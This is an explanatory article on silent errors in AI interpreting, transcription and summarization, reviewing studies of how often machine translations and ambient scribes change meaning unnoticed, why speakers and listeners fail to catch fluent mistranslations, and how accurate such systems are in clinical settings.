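# Silent errors in AI interpreting, transcription and summarization

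## What does it mean for an AI intermediary to make a silent error?

An AI intermediary conveys one person's message to another in a different language, as written text, or in a shorter form. Phone apps and meeting software translate speech while people talk, captioning tools turn speech into text, and note-taking tools condense a consultation or meeting into a page. All of these tools sometimes change the meaning of what a person said. The error is silent when neither the speaker nor the recipient can see any sign of it.

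Suppose a clinician who speaks only English tells a patient who speaks only Spanish, "Do not take this with alcohol." The translation app should play "No tome esto con alcohol," but it drops the first word and plays "Tome esto con alcohol," which is flawless Spanish for the opposite instruction. The patient nods, so the clinician goes on to the next point.

The clinician doesn't know enough Spanish to notice that the app left the "no" out of her instruction about alcohol. The patient can tell whether the Spanish sounds right, but he doesn't understand English, so he can't tell whether it matches what she said. Only the app had both sentences to compare, and it gave no warning. The patient might still ask about the instruction, because it is strange for a clinician to recommend alcohol. If the app had made the same error with "Do not take this with food", he would have had no reason to ask,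 since many medicines are taken with food. Whether an error is silent therefore depends on the people and the setting as well as on the output. A bilingual nurse in the room would notice the missing "no" at once. A garbled sentence or an English word left in the Spanish is also an error, but it isn't silent because the patient would notice it.

### Who could check, and with what

Interpreting means conveying speech from one language to another while the participants are talking. Machine interpreting does this automatically, delivering the result as speech or text. Transcription turns speech into text in the same language, either live as captions or afterwards as a record. When several people are talking, a transcript also needs diarization (dividing the recording into stretches and grouping them by speaker) and speaker attribution (assigning each word to the person who said it). Summarization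 produces a shorter version, which has to leave things out, so a reader cannot treat an omission as a sign that something went wrong.

Products combine these tasks. An ambient scribe, for example, listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation from England, notes that such tools also write patient letters, referrals and discharge letters. The user may not know which task the system is performing. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, warns that a translation assistant may begin to summarize or simplify without the user fully noticing.

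The chance that someone will check the output varies a good deal between these settings. In interpreting, neither party can compare the original with the interpretation. With same-language captions, any hearing person in the room could compare the text with the speech, but they have little reason to read what they have just heard. A deaf reader who depends on the captions can't hear the speech, so she can notice nonsense or a line that clashes with the slides or the speaker's face, but she will miss a plausible wrong word.

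With an ambient scribe, the clinician has the job of checking the draft. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of a rollout at the Cleveland Clinic, says the clinician is to "review, edit, and sign" it. This is a real safeguard, and clinicians do use it. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* refers to considerable manual editing before notes enter the record. But the clinician is checking against memory, perhaps at the end of a long day, and the patient, who knows best what he said, may never see the note. People who attended a meeting could spot a mistake in its summary, but they have the least need to read it. The summary is most useful to colleagues who missed the meeting, and they are the least able to check it.

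| Setting | Person | What the person has | What could reveal an error | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine interpreting | Speaker | Own words, the listener's reaction | A reply that does not fit | During the conversation |
| Machine interpreting | Listener | The output, the situation | A statement that makes no sense here | During the conversation |
| Live captions | Deaf reader | The text, the speaker's face, any slides | Wording that clashes with the topic | During the event |
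| Live captions | Hearing participant | Both speech and text | Direct comparison, if they look | During the event |
| Clinical note | Clinician | Memory of the visit, the draft | Comparison from memory | Before signing |
| Clinical note | Patient | Memory of the visit, often no note | Nothing, unless the patient opens the record | Later, if ever |
| Clinical note | Next clinician | The note | A conflict with other records or with the patient's account | At a later visit |
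| Meeting summary | Participant | Memory of the meeting, the summary | Comparison from memory | Afterwards |
| Meeting summary | Absent colleague | The summary | A question to someone who attended, or the recording if one exists | Afterwards, perhaps too late |

### Fluent and wrong

Fluency is how natural the output reads or sounds in its own language. Adequacy is how much of the source's meaning the output preserves. A recipient without access to the source can judge only fluency, and may be tempted to assume that fluent output is also adequate.

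The test sentences in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), a study of how lay users perceive and rely on imperfect translations, show how wrong a fluent translation can be. The Spanish sentence "Habían varias pantallas chicas" is about several small screens, but its English translation reads "There were several girls in glasses." That is normal English, so nothing in it would alert a reader who doesn't know Spanish. Another sentence, about writing thoughts about a book on a sticky note, is translated as "I wrote my thoughts on the sticky book," which is at least odd enough to make a reader stop.

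Two kinds of adequacy error have their own names. A hallucination is output content that has no basis in the source, such as a penicillin allergy in a clinical note when nobody mentioned penicillin. An omission is important source content that is missing from the output. The girls in glasses are an ordinary mistranslation rather than either of these, because "chicas" can mean "girls" as well as "small", which gives the error a basis in the source. Writers on ambient scribes often distinguish errors of omission from errors of commission instead, as *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* does. Commission covers any wrong content, whatever its origin.

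Other things being equal, an omission is probably harder to notice than a hallucination. A reader can see a hallucinated allergy on the page and question it. When the "no" is lost in the hypothetical example, the remaining words still form a good sentence, so there is no sign that anything is missing. Briva-Iglesias gives lost negation as one way a chain of tools can fail even though each tool performs reasonably on its own task.

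Meaning can also change when no words are omitted or invented. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, describes translations that make cautious or conditional medical advice sound definite, or urgent guidance sound optional. She also describes a case, hypothetical like the one about alcohol, in which a patient uses an idiom for tightness in the chest. The system translates it as "discomfort" instead of "pressure", and the clinician delays further tests.

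The usual measure of transcription quality is blind to most of this. Word error rate (WER) compares a transcript with a correct one and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), then divides by the number of words the speaker actually said (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a pharmacist says, "You can't take these tablets with wine or beer tonight." A transcript that reads "You can take these tablets with wine or beer tonight" reverses the advice, but only one of the ten words is wrong, so its WER is 10%. Another transcript reads "You can't take this tablet with wine or a beer tonight." It has two substitutions and one insertion, for a WER of 30%, but following it would do no harm. By this standard measure, the dangerous transcript is three times as good. WER is a sensible way to compare systems over hours of speech, where these mismatches may even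 out, but it doesn't measure whether a particular sentence is safe to act on. For healthcare, Briva-Iglesias wants evaluators to weight errors by their possible clinical consequences, which would rank the harmless transcript above the dangerous one.

### Why nobody asks "what?"

People who share a language routinely catch misunderstandings through what Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call grounding. Speaker and listener work together until both believe that the listener has understood the speaker "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The speaker first presents an utterance, and the listener then accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that although Alan had already uttered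 the question, he didn't succeed in asking it until he had confirmed what she heard.

The evidence can be an "uh huh" or a nod, a reply that fits, or continued attention. People give more evidence when the exact words matter. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator over 70% of the time.

When the evidence is bad, people start a repair, the process of detecting and resolving problems of speaking, hearing and understanding. In *Repair*, Albert and de Ruiter (2018) describe who can begin one. Speakers may stop and correct themselves, or a listener may say "huh?" A listener's reply may also reveal a misunderstanding, which the speaker then corrects ("No, I mean Al").

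In the alcohol example, none of these openings reliably exposes the error. The clinician has no reason to correct herself, because what she said was fine. The patient heard a clear sentence, so he has no reason to say "huh?" His reply reveals the error only if it fits what he heard but not what she said. A nod fits both, and "Even wine?" probably does too. "So I should have a drink with it?" would expose the problem, provided the app translates it correctly. Patients are therefore better protected when they talk than when they politely agree.

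Clark and Brennan distinguish four states a listener may believe he is in, ranging from not noticing the utterance to understanding what the speaker meant. The patient would believe he was in the last of these. The scheme describes two people who share a language, and it does not cover someone who has correctly heard and fully understood a sentence the speaker never said.

Researchers disagree about how much evidence of understanding people want. Clark and Brennan hold that people look for positive signs of it, while Albert and de Ruiter, who work in the tradition of conversation analysis, describe people as carrying on as long as nothing signals a misunderstanding. The difference hardly matters for silent errors, because the nod is a positive sign and nothing in the smooth exchange signals a misunderstanding.

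A fluent intermediary may make matters worse by leading people to trust the exchange more than they should. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on non-expert users of machine translation, cites earlier research in which fluency and the flow of the dialogue falsely signalled reliability. Pauses may also become less informative. Clark and Brennan observe that people read meaning into even brief delays in conversation, but when an app needs a moment to process every turn, a puzzled pause looks much like an ordinary one.

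All of this supports live checking, which means finding an error while the conversation is still going on and people can correct it. Faults tend to snowball, as Clark and Brennan put it, and in media where the message arrives later, it takes much more effort for the other party to correct them. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) makes the same point about translated conversation, where errors can accumulate and distort what the two sides think they have agreed. A misheard dose takes one sentence to fix during the visit, but once it has been copied into a note and then into a referral letter, somebody has to notice the error before anyone can fix it.

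### What an interpreter can do about it

A human interpreter understands both versions and is therefore the only person in the room who could notice the missing "no". Lopez Vera stresses that an interpreter who is unsure what a patient meant can ask, and can say so if the doubt remains. In her chest-pain case, a professional would be trained to clarify the idiom and convey its urgency. AI output, she argues, sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. Her article is a viewpoint without original data, and human interpreters also make mistakes, including ones they do not notice. Still, an interpreter can start a repair, as can either speaker. If a system never requests clarification and never flags uncertainty, only the two speakers can start one, and they lack the evidence that it is needed.

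A system could in principle ask a question or flag a doubtful phrase. Quality estimation, which automatically scores a translation without a correct version to compare it with, is one attempt to signal possible errors. Another is backtranslation, in which the system translates its output back into the source language so that the sender can compare the result with the original. Savoldi and colleagues note that lay users often backtranslate by hand, and that the method's soundness is still disputed. Such aids are meant to encourage appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. Trusting all output fails this aim, and so does distrusting all of it, since a patient who ignores every translated instruction also ignores the correct ones.

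### How widely people use these systems

The availability of machine interpreting is easy to document. In October 2026, Google extended real-time speech translation in Google Meet, its video-meeting service, to 63 languages (Google, 2026). *Google Meet expands real-time translation across 63 languages* (Steele, 2026) reports that participants switch it on for themselves and receive the translation as audio and captions, so a speaker can have an intermediary without doing anything. In December, *Google Translate Just Got Faster on iPhone With Gemini 4* (Blake, 2026) reported that the company's phone app was getting faster live speech translation in more than 70 languages, through any headphones. Language counts do not show how many people use these features, or for what.

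Medicine has better numbers. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed US physicians in January and February 2026, and 1,342 of them answered the question about which AI uses they had brought into their practice. In AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 18% named translation services, against 14% in 2024. The category does not separate live interpreting from the translation of documents. Note-writing and summarizing were more common and growing faster:

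| Use in the physician's practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Translation services | 14% | 18% |

Doximity, a network for physicians, surveyed its own members and found that 29% used AI tools that work from speech in January 2026, up from 20% the previous April. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports lower use among British general practitioners. In its online survey from August 2025, 14% of 1,003 respondents used an ambient scribe, 39% intended to adopt one soon, and 46% had no plans to.

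Counting the institutions that have adopted ambient scribes makes the tools seem far more widespread than measuring their use does. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals using record software from Epic, the largest vendor, had adopted ambient scribes in June 2025. The study counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had installed such a tool or was still installing it. Those 1,744 hospitals make up about 27% of all 6,561 in the country, not counting any adopters that use other record software. Clinicians also may not use the tools available to them. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports that one academic health system gave a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025, and that by the end of March, 20.1% of visit notes involved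 it.

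## Can the people in the conversation notice the error?

Even when people can't compare a translation with the original, they know a good deal about what others are likely to say, so they might notice errors more often than the alcohol example suggests. Several research teams have tested this by letting people use faulty translations without any warning from the system.

### Planted errors in a museum

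The most direct test, reported in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, took place at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. Visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the building to find something she had lost. The analysis covers the 452 people who finished the task on their own. Of these, 63 said they knew no Spanish, 353 said they knew some and 36 said they knew it well.

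Each visitor saw four Spanish messages, one at a time, each with an English translation. The visitor judged whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures showed the place in the message, and rated their confidence in that choice. Then they found out whether they had chosen correctly. The first and fourth translations were accurate. The second and third contained the same kind of error, picked at random for each visitor from three kinds.

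Some visitors got bad English that still pointed to the right picture. "Miré un instrumento de cuerda en una vitrina" means "I looked at a string instrument in a display case," but was translated as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase." Anyone choosing between a music shop window and a karaoke wall would probably still pick the shop. Other visitors got translations that changed the meaning without affecting the choice of picture. For the rest, the changed meaning pointed to the wrong picture. "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" means "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages," which fits a picture of a floor with characters spread across it. The translation, "Write letters and signs of many languages," fits the other picture, a wall of sticky notes about favourite foreign words.

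In the table, "noticed" means that the group rated those translations significantly worse than correct ones.

| Visitor's Spanish | Bad English, right picture | Changed meaning, right picture | Changed meaning, wrong picture | Effect of the misleading translations on choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not noticed | Not noticed | Not noticed | More wrong choices |
| Some | Noticed | Not noticed | Not noticed | More wrong choices |
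| High | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed | No significant change |

The result in the top-left cell is surprising, because people don't need Spanish to see that "bristle instrument" is strange, and native English speakers who checked the materials beforehand did detect the bad English. But the 63 people were split across three kinds of error, with only about 21 for each, so a real difference in their ratings could easily have failed to reach significance. Some of them may also have noticed the strange English and attributed it to the woman who wrote the message. The result is therefore not good evidence that people with no Spanish can't recognise bad English.

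The result for visitors with some Spanish is much more reliable, because there were 353 of them. They missed the changes of meaning even though they had the original on the screen, could recognise some of its words, and had to say each time whether the translation was right. A patient listening to a phone app usually has none of those advantages.

Visitors' confidence did not help them notice errors either. Those who knew more Spanish were more confident, but the kind of error made no significant difference to confidence. In the experiment, people about to choose the wrong picture seemed to feel about as sure as people with an accurate translation.

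### Relying on a translation without trusting it

The researchers think visitors who didn't know Spanish relied on the translations because they couldn't assess them and didn't know what else to do, rather than because they believed them. The confidence ratings fit this explanation, since the people who depended most on the English were also the least sure of their choices. The strategies that visitors reported fit it too. Those who got the misleading translations were more likely to say they had compared the Spanish with the English, a sensible thing to try after a wrong answer, but this only helped those who knew Spanish well.

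The experiment can't fully settle the matter, though, because visitors had to pick one of two pictures and couldn't ask the woman what she meant or decline to answer. Even someone who thoroughly distrusted the English would still have used it, because it was better than guessing. The choices show that people act on translations they are unsure about when they have no alternative, but not whether they would have asked or declined if they could.

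Telling people that machines make mistakes should make them more careful if the problem is that they trust machines too much. But if they have no way to check the output, the same advice leaves them more worried and no better able to tell which sentence is wrong.

Other features of the study limit how far its results apply to a clinic or a housing office. Nothing depended on the visitors' choices. The researchers constructed the errors, partly by damaging the Spanish input before translating it, and kept the sentences short enough for children to read. They also warn that people who volunteer for a study in a museum may check translations more carefully than ordinary users do. Low stakes could have made visitors careless, but seeing the Spanish and being asked repeatedly for a judgment should have made them more alert, so it is hard to say whether people would notice errors more or less often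 in real use.

### Awkward wording costs more trust than lost meaning

The museum study built on a pilot, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018), in which awkward output damaged trust more than misleading output. Martindale and Carpuat showed 89 adults in the United States five machine translations of news passages. Respondents rated their trust in the system after each passage, then read a human translation of it and rated the system again. The groups differed only in the fourth passage, where 29 people saw a good translation, 28 saw a fluent but misleading one, and 32 saw an awkward one that was closer to the original meaning.

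Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the disfluent passage but recovered as soon as a good one followed. After the misleading passage, trust fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Even reading the correct human translation made no clear difference to respondents' trust in the misleading passage, which they rated at 3.00 before and 3.11 afterwards.

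Martindale and Carpuat had expected the opposite. In an earlier experiment on face recognition, people lost more trust in a system when they had accepted its wrong suggestion than when they had rejected it, so misleading translations should have reduced trust too. One possible explanation is that respondents didn't realise they had been misled. The survey checked that they understood the machine translation, but not that they understood the human one or saw the conflict between the two. The pilot also used only one example of each kind of error, so it is weak evidence for a general rule, though others have since relied on it. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), for instance, cites it for the view that incomplete or unnatural output is often the easiest sign of error for users to detect.

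The museum visitors reacted somewhat differently from the people in the pilot. At the end, they rated their willingness to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 2.81 after bad English, 2.90 after misleading translations and 3.00 after changes of meaning that did not affect their choice of picture. The gaps are small, but the first two scores were significantly lower than the third. The most likely reason is that visitors who chose the wrong picture found out at once, while people in the pilot had to discover the conflict by comparing two passages of news.

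If that is right, people can learn from a wrong translation when it has a consequence they can see. But a silent error seldom has a visible consequence during the conversation. People will therefore learn from ordinary use mostly about the errors that sound bad, and they may come to judge an app by those.

### When the other person can answer

People in a conversation can ask each other what they mean when a message is unclear. Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, studied whether this helps. In 2021 they set up 19 text chats through Google Translate, with one person writing in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo. The pairs played a tenant and landlord, a cleaner and client, or a prospective nanny and a parent. Participants saw their own messages and translations of their partner's, but not the originals. They marked anything confusing with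 an emoji that their partner couldn't see, and the researchers later reviewed the full record with them.

People judged the translations by how natural they sounded and whether the conversation flowed. This often worked, because bad translations tend to be clumsy or out of place, but it failed when a wrong translation was fluent and made sense in context. In one chat, a parent wrote that a child had a cashew allergy and asked about experience with allergies and training with an EpiPen, the injector for severe reactions. The Igbo speaker understood from the translation that the child was stubborn, and replied that he could handle them. The parent took this as an answer about the allergy and moved on. The Igbo speaker said at the start of his interview, "I understood everything," and only realised he hadn't when he saw the transcript.

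This response is like the nod in the alcohol example, except that it is a complete and relevant sentence. It would make equal sense whether the child was stubborn or allergic.

Robertson and Díaz call such uncaught mistranslations rare, but their method probably missed some. They asked the bilingual participants to reconsider every message they had received in light of the original. But with participants who wrote in English, they focused on messages marked as confusing, and participants would not have marked a message they had confidently misunderstood.

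Participants who found part of a message confusing usually did not ask what it meant. They ignored that part in 60 turns, guessed at its meaning in 21, and asked for clarification in 20. In one conversation, an Igbo speaker wished his partner a good time, which was translated into English as "I have a night time." The pair were supposed to be arranging a meeting, so the partner, who knew that something was wrong, reasonably guessed that the man was available at night and carried on.

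When people guess at the meaning of a bad translation or ignore it, the conversation keeps moving, and the other person may take this as a sign of having been understood. The two people can also experience the same conversation differently. One Igbo speaker described his chat as smooth, while his English-speaking partner said she would have been "super frustrated" had it been real. The person who receives the better translations has little idea how bad the partner's are, and may be puzzled when the partner asks for clarification.

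People also noticed oddities but attributed them to the other person instead of the translation. A tenant's polite question about when someone could fix the ceiling reached the landlord as "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling," and the landlord was surprised at the tenant's tone. Another participant saw the Tagalog phrase "Sige po" ("Okay") left untranslated in an otherwise fluent message and thought it might be slang from another generation. Even an error as visible as an untranslated phrase didn't reliably lead the reader to suspect the translation.

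These were role-plays, and a real parent would presumably press harder about an allergy. On the other hand, at least one person in every pair knew both languages and could sometimes work out what a clumsy literal translation meant, which people who need the app can't do.

### Spoken conversation

Speech adds tone of voice and facial expression, but also delay and misheard words. Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues (2025), in *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings*, recorded video calls between people who spoke different languages and read live translations of each other on screen. Two annotators looked for misunderstandings in 14 of these meetings, each between two people, and together marked 222. The speakers seemed to notice 57% of them soon afterwards, for instance repeating themselves or asking a question, while the other 43% went unrecognised.

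The 43% figure covers misunderstandings from all causes, so it is not the share of translation errors that are silent. Translation and transcription errors caused only 36.5% of the misunderstandings. The rest came from delays, technical faults and the ordinary confusion that also happens between people who share a language, and the published figures do not show how awareness varied with the cause. The total also counts some misunderstandings twice, because both annotators worked on most of the meetings. Silent errors may be underrepresented, because the annotators read corrected English versions of what each person had said. If a wrong translation on the screen drew a reply that happened to fit, the corrected text would show a normal exchange with nothing to mark.

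Speakers recognised 64% of the misunderstandings in meetings with a Czech speaker and 47% in the others. Čechovič and colleagues suspect that shared background knowledge helped, since many of the Czech meetings were between a professor and his students. That is plausible, and it would mean that a patient and doctor meeting for the first time are likely to miss more misunderstandings than people who know each other.

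Some participants complained that the system displayed short affirmative sentences in response to any sound. If it displays "yes" when the listener coughs, the speaker receives the evidence of understanding that people look for in conversation, even though the listener has said nothing. Others reported mistranslations of talk about the conversation itself, such as a question about who should speak first. People need that kind of talk to sort out a misunderstanding.

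A speaker who gets no useful reply has almost no way to tell whether the translation is wrong. In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), 174 people who didn't know Portuguese read scripted requests aloud in English, and four systems translated them into Portuguese. The speakers rated how satisfied they were with each translation, how much they trusted it and whether they would use it. They then rated it again after seeing how well a Portuguese reader had understood it and how a bilingual judge had scored it. With that information, the average rating fell in every group, by 0.19 to 0.40 points on a five-point scale.

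Bilingual judges gave lower scores to translations of requests by native Hindi speakers than to those by Black Americans, although the evidence for this gap was weak (p < 0.1). But before they saw any results, the Hindi speakers gave slightly higher ratings, 3.76 against 3.68. The speakers' unaided ratings would therefore have been a poor guide to which translations were worse, though this doesn't prove that they couldn't judge quality, since people use rating scales differently.

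Many apps let speakers check one stage of the process by showing a transcript of their words in their own language. *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* (Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues, 2025) tested Google Translate in early 2023 on a role-played visit with a feverish child. A professional interpreter played the caregiver in one of five languages, and a clinician who knew both languages played an English-speaking doctor. Both watched the transcript of their own speech and repeated themselves if it was wrong. The transcript exposed the problem in 55 of the 89 passages the app misinterpreted, but not in the other 34.

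The on-screen transcript helped speakers notice when the app misheard them, as when it recognised "little one" as "Italy won", but not when it recognised every word correctly and then translated them wrongly. In Spanish, where misheard words caused most of the trouble, only 4 of 26 misinterpretations went unnoticed, compared with 12 of 17 in Mandarin. The testers were bilingual and had been told to look at the screen continually, which a worried parent may not do.

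### Which errors come to light

Some of the 34 errors that the speaker couldn't have seen would have been obvious to the listener. When an Urdu-speaking caregiver said that the child would normally have had two or three extra diapers, the app translated this into English as "between one and 2000 diapers." In three of the languages, it translated the child's congestion as a traffic jam. But when the caregiver said in French that the boy was very congested, the app translated this as "really pissed off," which a doctor could easily believe of a sick child.

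The people in a conversation can notice an error on their own when its wording is odd for the situation, or when it leads to a reply that makes no sense to the person who spoke first. Odd wording helps only if the listener knows the subject well enough to find it odd, and asks about it instead of guessing.

A plausible wrong dose, date or negation meets neither condition, and neither did the lost "no" in the instruction about food. This is an inference, because none of these studies planted such an error in a live conversation, but related evidence is consistent with it. Museum visitors who knew some Spanish missed changes of meaning even with the original in front of them, and the parent accepted an answer about the wrong problem. Brandenberger and colleagues found that the app was liable to confuse four and ten in Mandarin, particularly with a Taiwanese dialect. A listener who hears "ten"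 when the speaker said "four" has no reason to object if ten is also a normal number of tablets or days.

Wrong numbers are dangerous when they are large enough errors to hurt someone but small enough to believe, such as a doubled dose. People will notice a figure as implausible as two thousand diapers, and a dose that is wrong by a hundredth may do no harm. A wrong date can be far off and still be believable, because an appointment could fall on almost any day in the next few months. The clinic may discover the mistake only when the patient fails to arrive, and may well blame the patient.

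## How accurate are machine interpreters, and what do their errors do?

People in a conversation tend to miss mistranslations that sound plausible, so it matters how often machines produce them. In recent tests, the share of passages with an error that could affect a patient's care ranged from 7% to 92%. The language accounts for much of that range, and so does whether the speaker is reading from a script or talking spontaneously.

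### From one voice to another

Most commercial machine interpreters are cascades, or chains of separate programs. When a clinician says "Do not take this with alcohol," a speech recogniser turns the sound into English text, a translation program turns that text into Spanish, and a speech synthesiser reads the Spanish aloud. Each program normally receives only the output of the one before it. If the recogniser drops the "not", the translation program receives "Do take this with alcohol" and will translate that accurately into Spanish.

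Some cascades have extra steps. Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, describe an app from UTHealth Houston that uses the earlier dialogue and a medical vocabulary to adjust the transcript before translating it. This can fix a misrecognised drug name, but it can presumably also replace a correct, unusual word with a more expected one.

A direct model uses one neural network to turn speech in one language into text or speech in another. It doesn't have to produce an English transcript first, so it avoids passing on a misrecognised word as if it were certain. In principle it can also use tone and emphasis, which a transcript leaves out.

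A direct model doesn't produce an intermediate transcript for the speaker to check. A cascade can show her the transcript it is about to translate, which exposes misheard words but not mistranslated ones, as in the role-played visit with the feverish child. A product with a direct model may still display a transcript, but as a separate output from the translation, so a correct transcript is weaker evidence that the translation started from the right words. Users can't easily find out which design they have. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, Ding (2026) tested five commercial products that all displayed a running transcript, and points out that the display doesn't establish how any of them works inside.

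Ding and a second rater checked whether the serious errors that the systems made from English into Chinese began in the English transcript. For one of the strongest systems, the transcript already contained the mistake behind four of five serious errors in a prepared speech, but only two of 11 in an interview. A speaker watching the screen could therefore have caught most of the serious errors in the speech but few of those in the interview.

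Neither design is clearly more accurate. Attanasio and colleagues compared three direct models with one cascade by having English speakers send spoken requests to Portuguese readers. The cascade and one direct model, Voxtral, got the best ratings, and the choice of model affected the ratings more than any other factor the researchers analysed. After learning how well the reader had understood them, the speakers rated only about half of the translations as usable.

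### Translating before the sentence is finished

A conference interpreter has to start translating before the speaker stops, so a machine doing the same job needs a rule for when to start. The simplest is called wait-k. The system waits for the first k words, produces one word of translation, and then produces one more for each new word it receives until the speaker finishes. Its t-th word comes after it has received k + t − 1 words of the original. A larger k gives the system more context but lengthens the delay.

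The trouble comes with languages that put decisive words late. The German sentence "Ich habe die Tabletten heute Morgen nicht genommen" means "I didn't take the tablets this morning," but its last two words are "not" and "taken". With k = 3, the system has to choose an English verb when it has received only "I have the tablets". Suppose it picks "took", a fair guess when people are discussing medicine:

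| German words received | Newest German word | English word produced |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | die (the) | I |
| 4 | Tabletten (tablets) | took |
| 5 | heute (today) | the |
| 6 | Morgen (morning) | tablets |
| 7 | nicht (not) | this |
| 8 | genommen (taken) | morning |

By the time "nicht" arrives, the listener has already heard "I took the tablets". With k = 6, the system would have received "nicht" before producing its second word and "genommen" before its third, so it could have begun with "I didn't take". But it would have had to wait for most of the sentence first, and a longer sentence would need a longer wait.

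Commercial systems can use more elaborate rules, and those that display text can correct it later, which is harder to do with speech. Ding scored only the final text on the screen, so the results exclude any text that a viewer read before the system changed it.

Human interpreters face the same problem but have more ways to handle it. An interpreter who expects the verb to come late can wait, or start with a safe phrase such as "As for the tablets this morning". If she guesses wrong, she can say so. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025) describes current speech translation systems as rather static by comparison, because they don't adapt to the situation as interpreters do.

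Phone apps for face-to-face conversation usually avoid the problem by waiting until the speaker has finished, which causes a delay. LingualAI took 9.7 seconds on average to recognise, translate and speak each message. Singh and colleagues consider this within the normal range of conversational pauses, but that is hard to accept, since people who share a language usually reply in well under a second.

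### Errors in written instructions

Most of the clinical evidence concerns written translation, which is easier to test than speech. In a study still quoted today, *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) ran 100 sets of discharge instructions typed by emergency doctors, containing 647 sentences, through Google Translate. Clinicians then compared the originals with translations of the output back into English. They judged 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese ones accurate, and found potential for significant harm in 15 Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 Chinese ones (8%).

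One instruction told the patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until they could speak to the kidney doctor. Clinicians use "hold" to mean stop taking it. The Chinese translation told the patient to keep taking the medicine and the Spanish one to keep it, and the clinicians rated both errors as life-threatening. Sentences about medication were riskier than average, and 6% of their Spanish translations and 16% of their Chinese ones had the potential to cause harm. Some errors came from accurate translations of a doctor's typo. "You have a low back stain" was translated as a patch or a spot on the back, but an English reader would have seen that the doctor meant "strain".

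Even a low error rate per sentence can make a harmful error likely over a whole conversation. If each sentence has a 2% chance of a harmful error and the errors are independent, a 50-sentence exchange has about a 64% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98^50). If the chance per sentence is 8%, that rises to over 98%.

Real errors aren't independent. A system that gets a drug name wrong will often get it wrong again, and a noisy room spoils several sentences in a row. At a 2% error rate, the average is still one error in 50 sentences, but the errors fall in fewer conversations, so 64% is probably too high. Discharge instructions also contain little except information that the patient needs, while much of any conversation, such as "Take a seat," would be harmless if mistranslated.

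In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) compared the machine with human translators, which Khoong and colleagues had not done. They divided 34 real sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators, who didn't know which version came from a machine, looked for errors that could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

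| Language | Sections with such an error, machine | Sections, professional | Whole documents, machine | Whole documents, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The professionals' error rates were also surprisingly high, with more than half of their Chinese translations containing at least one error that the graders thought could affect care. Either professional translation is much less reliable than hospitals assume, or the graders set a low bar for "could affect care", and we can't tell which from the published scores. The comparison within each language is more informative than the absolute rates, because the same grader scored both versions of a document.

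In the Spanish row, the machine and the professionals each produced ten bad sections, but the professionals' were clustered in four documents while the machine's were spread over eight. With numbers this small, the difference may be due to chance.

Martos and colleagues tested a neural translation system, a program that only translates. The hospital had chosen it over a large language model after a brief trial, partly because its informatics staff feared hallucinations. That may have been the wrong choice for some languages. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* reports no harmful errors by ChatGPT-4 in Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each got at least 90% of sentences right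 in Spanish and Chinese. Both did worse in Russian, where the review *Beyond translation* gives figures of about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and about 80% for Google Translate.

Haitian Creole has become a standard example of a language that machines translate badly. Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* covers a February 2026 paper in which Anyaegbuna and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, contrast strong results in Spanish with failures in Haitian Creole. But as Slator describes it, the paper proposes validating medical translations by testing whether patients know what to do after reading them, and reports no new measurements.

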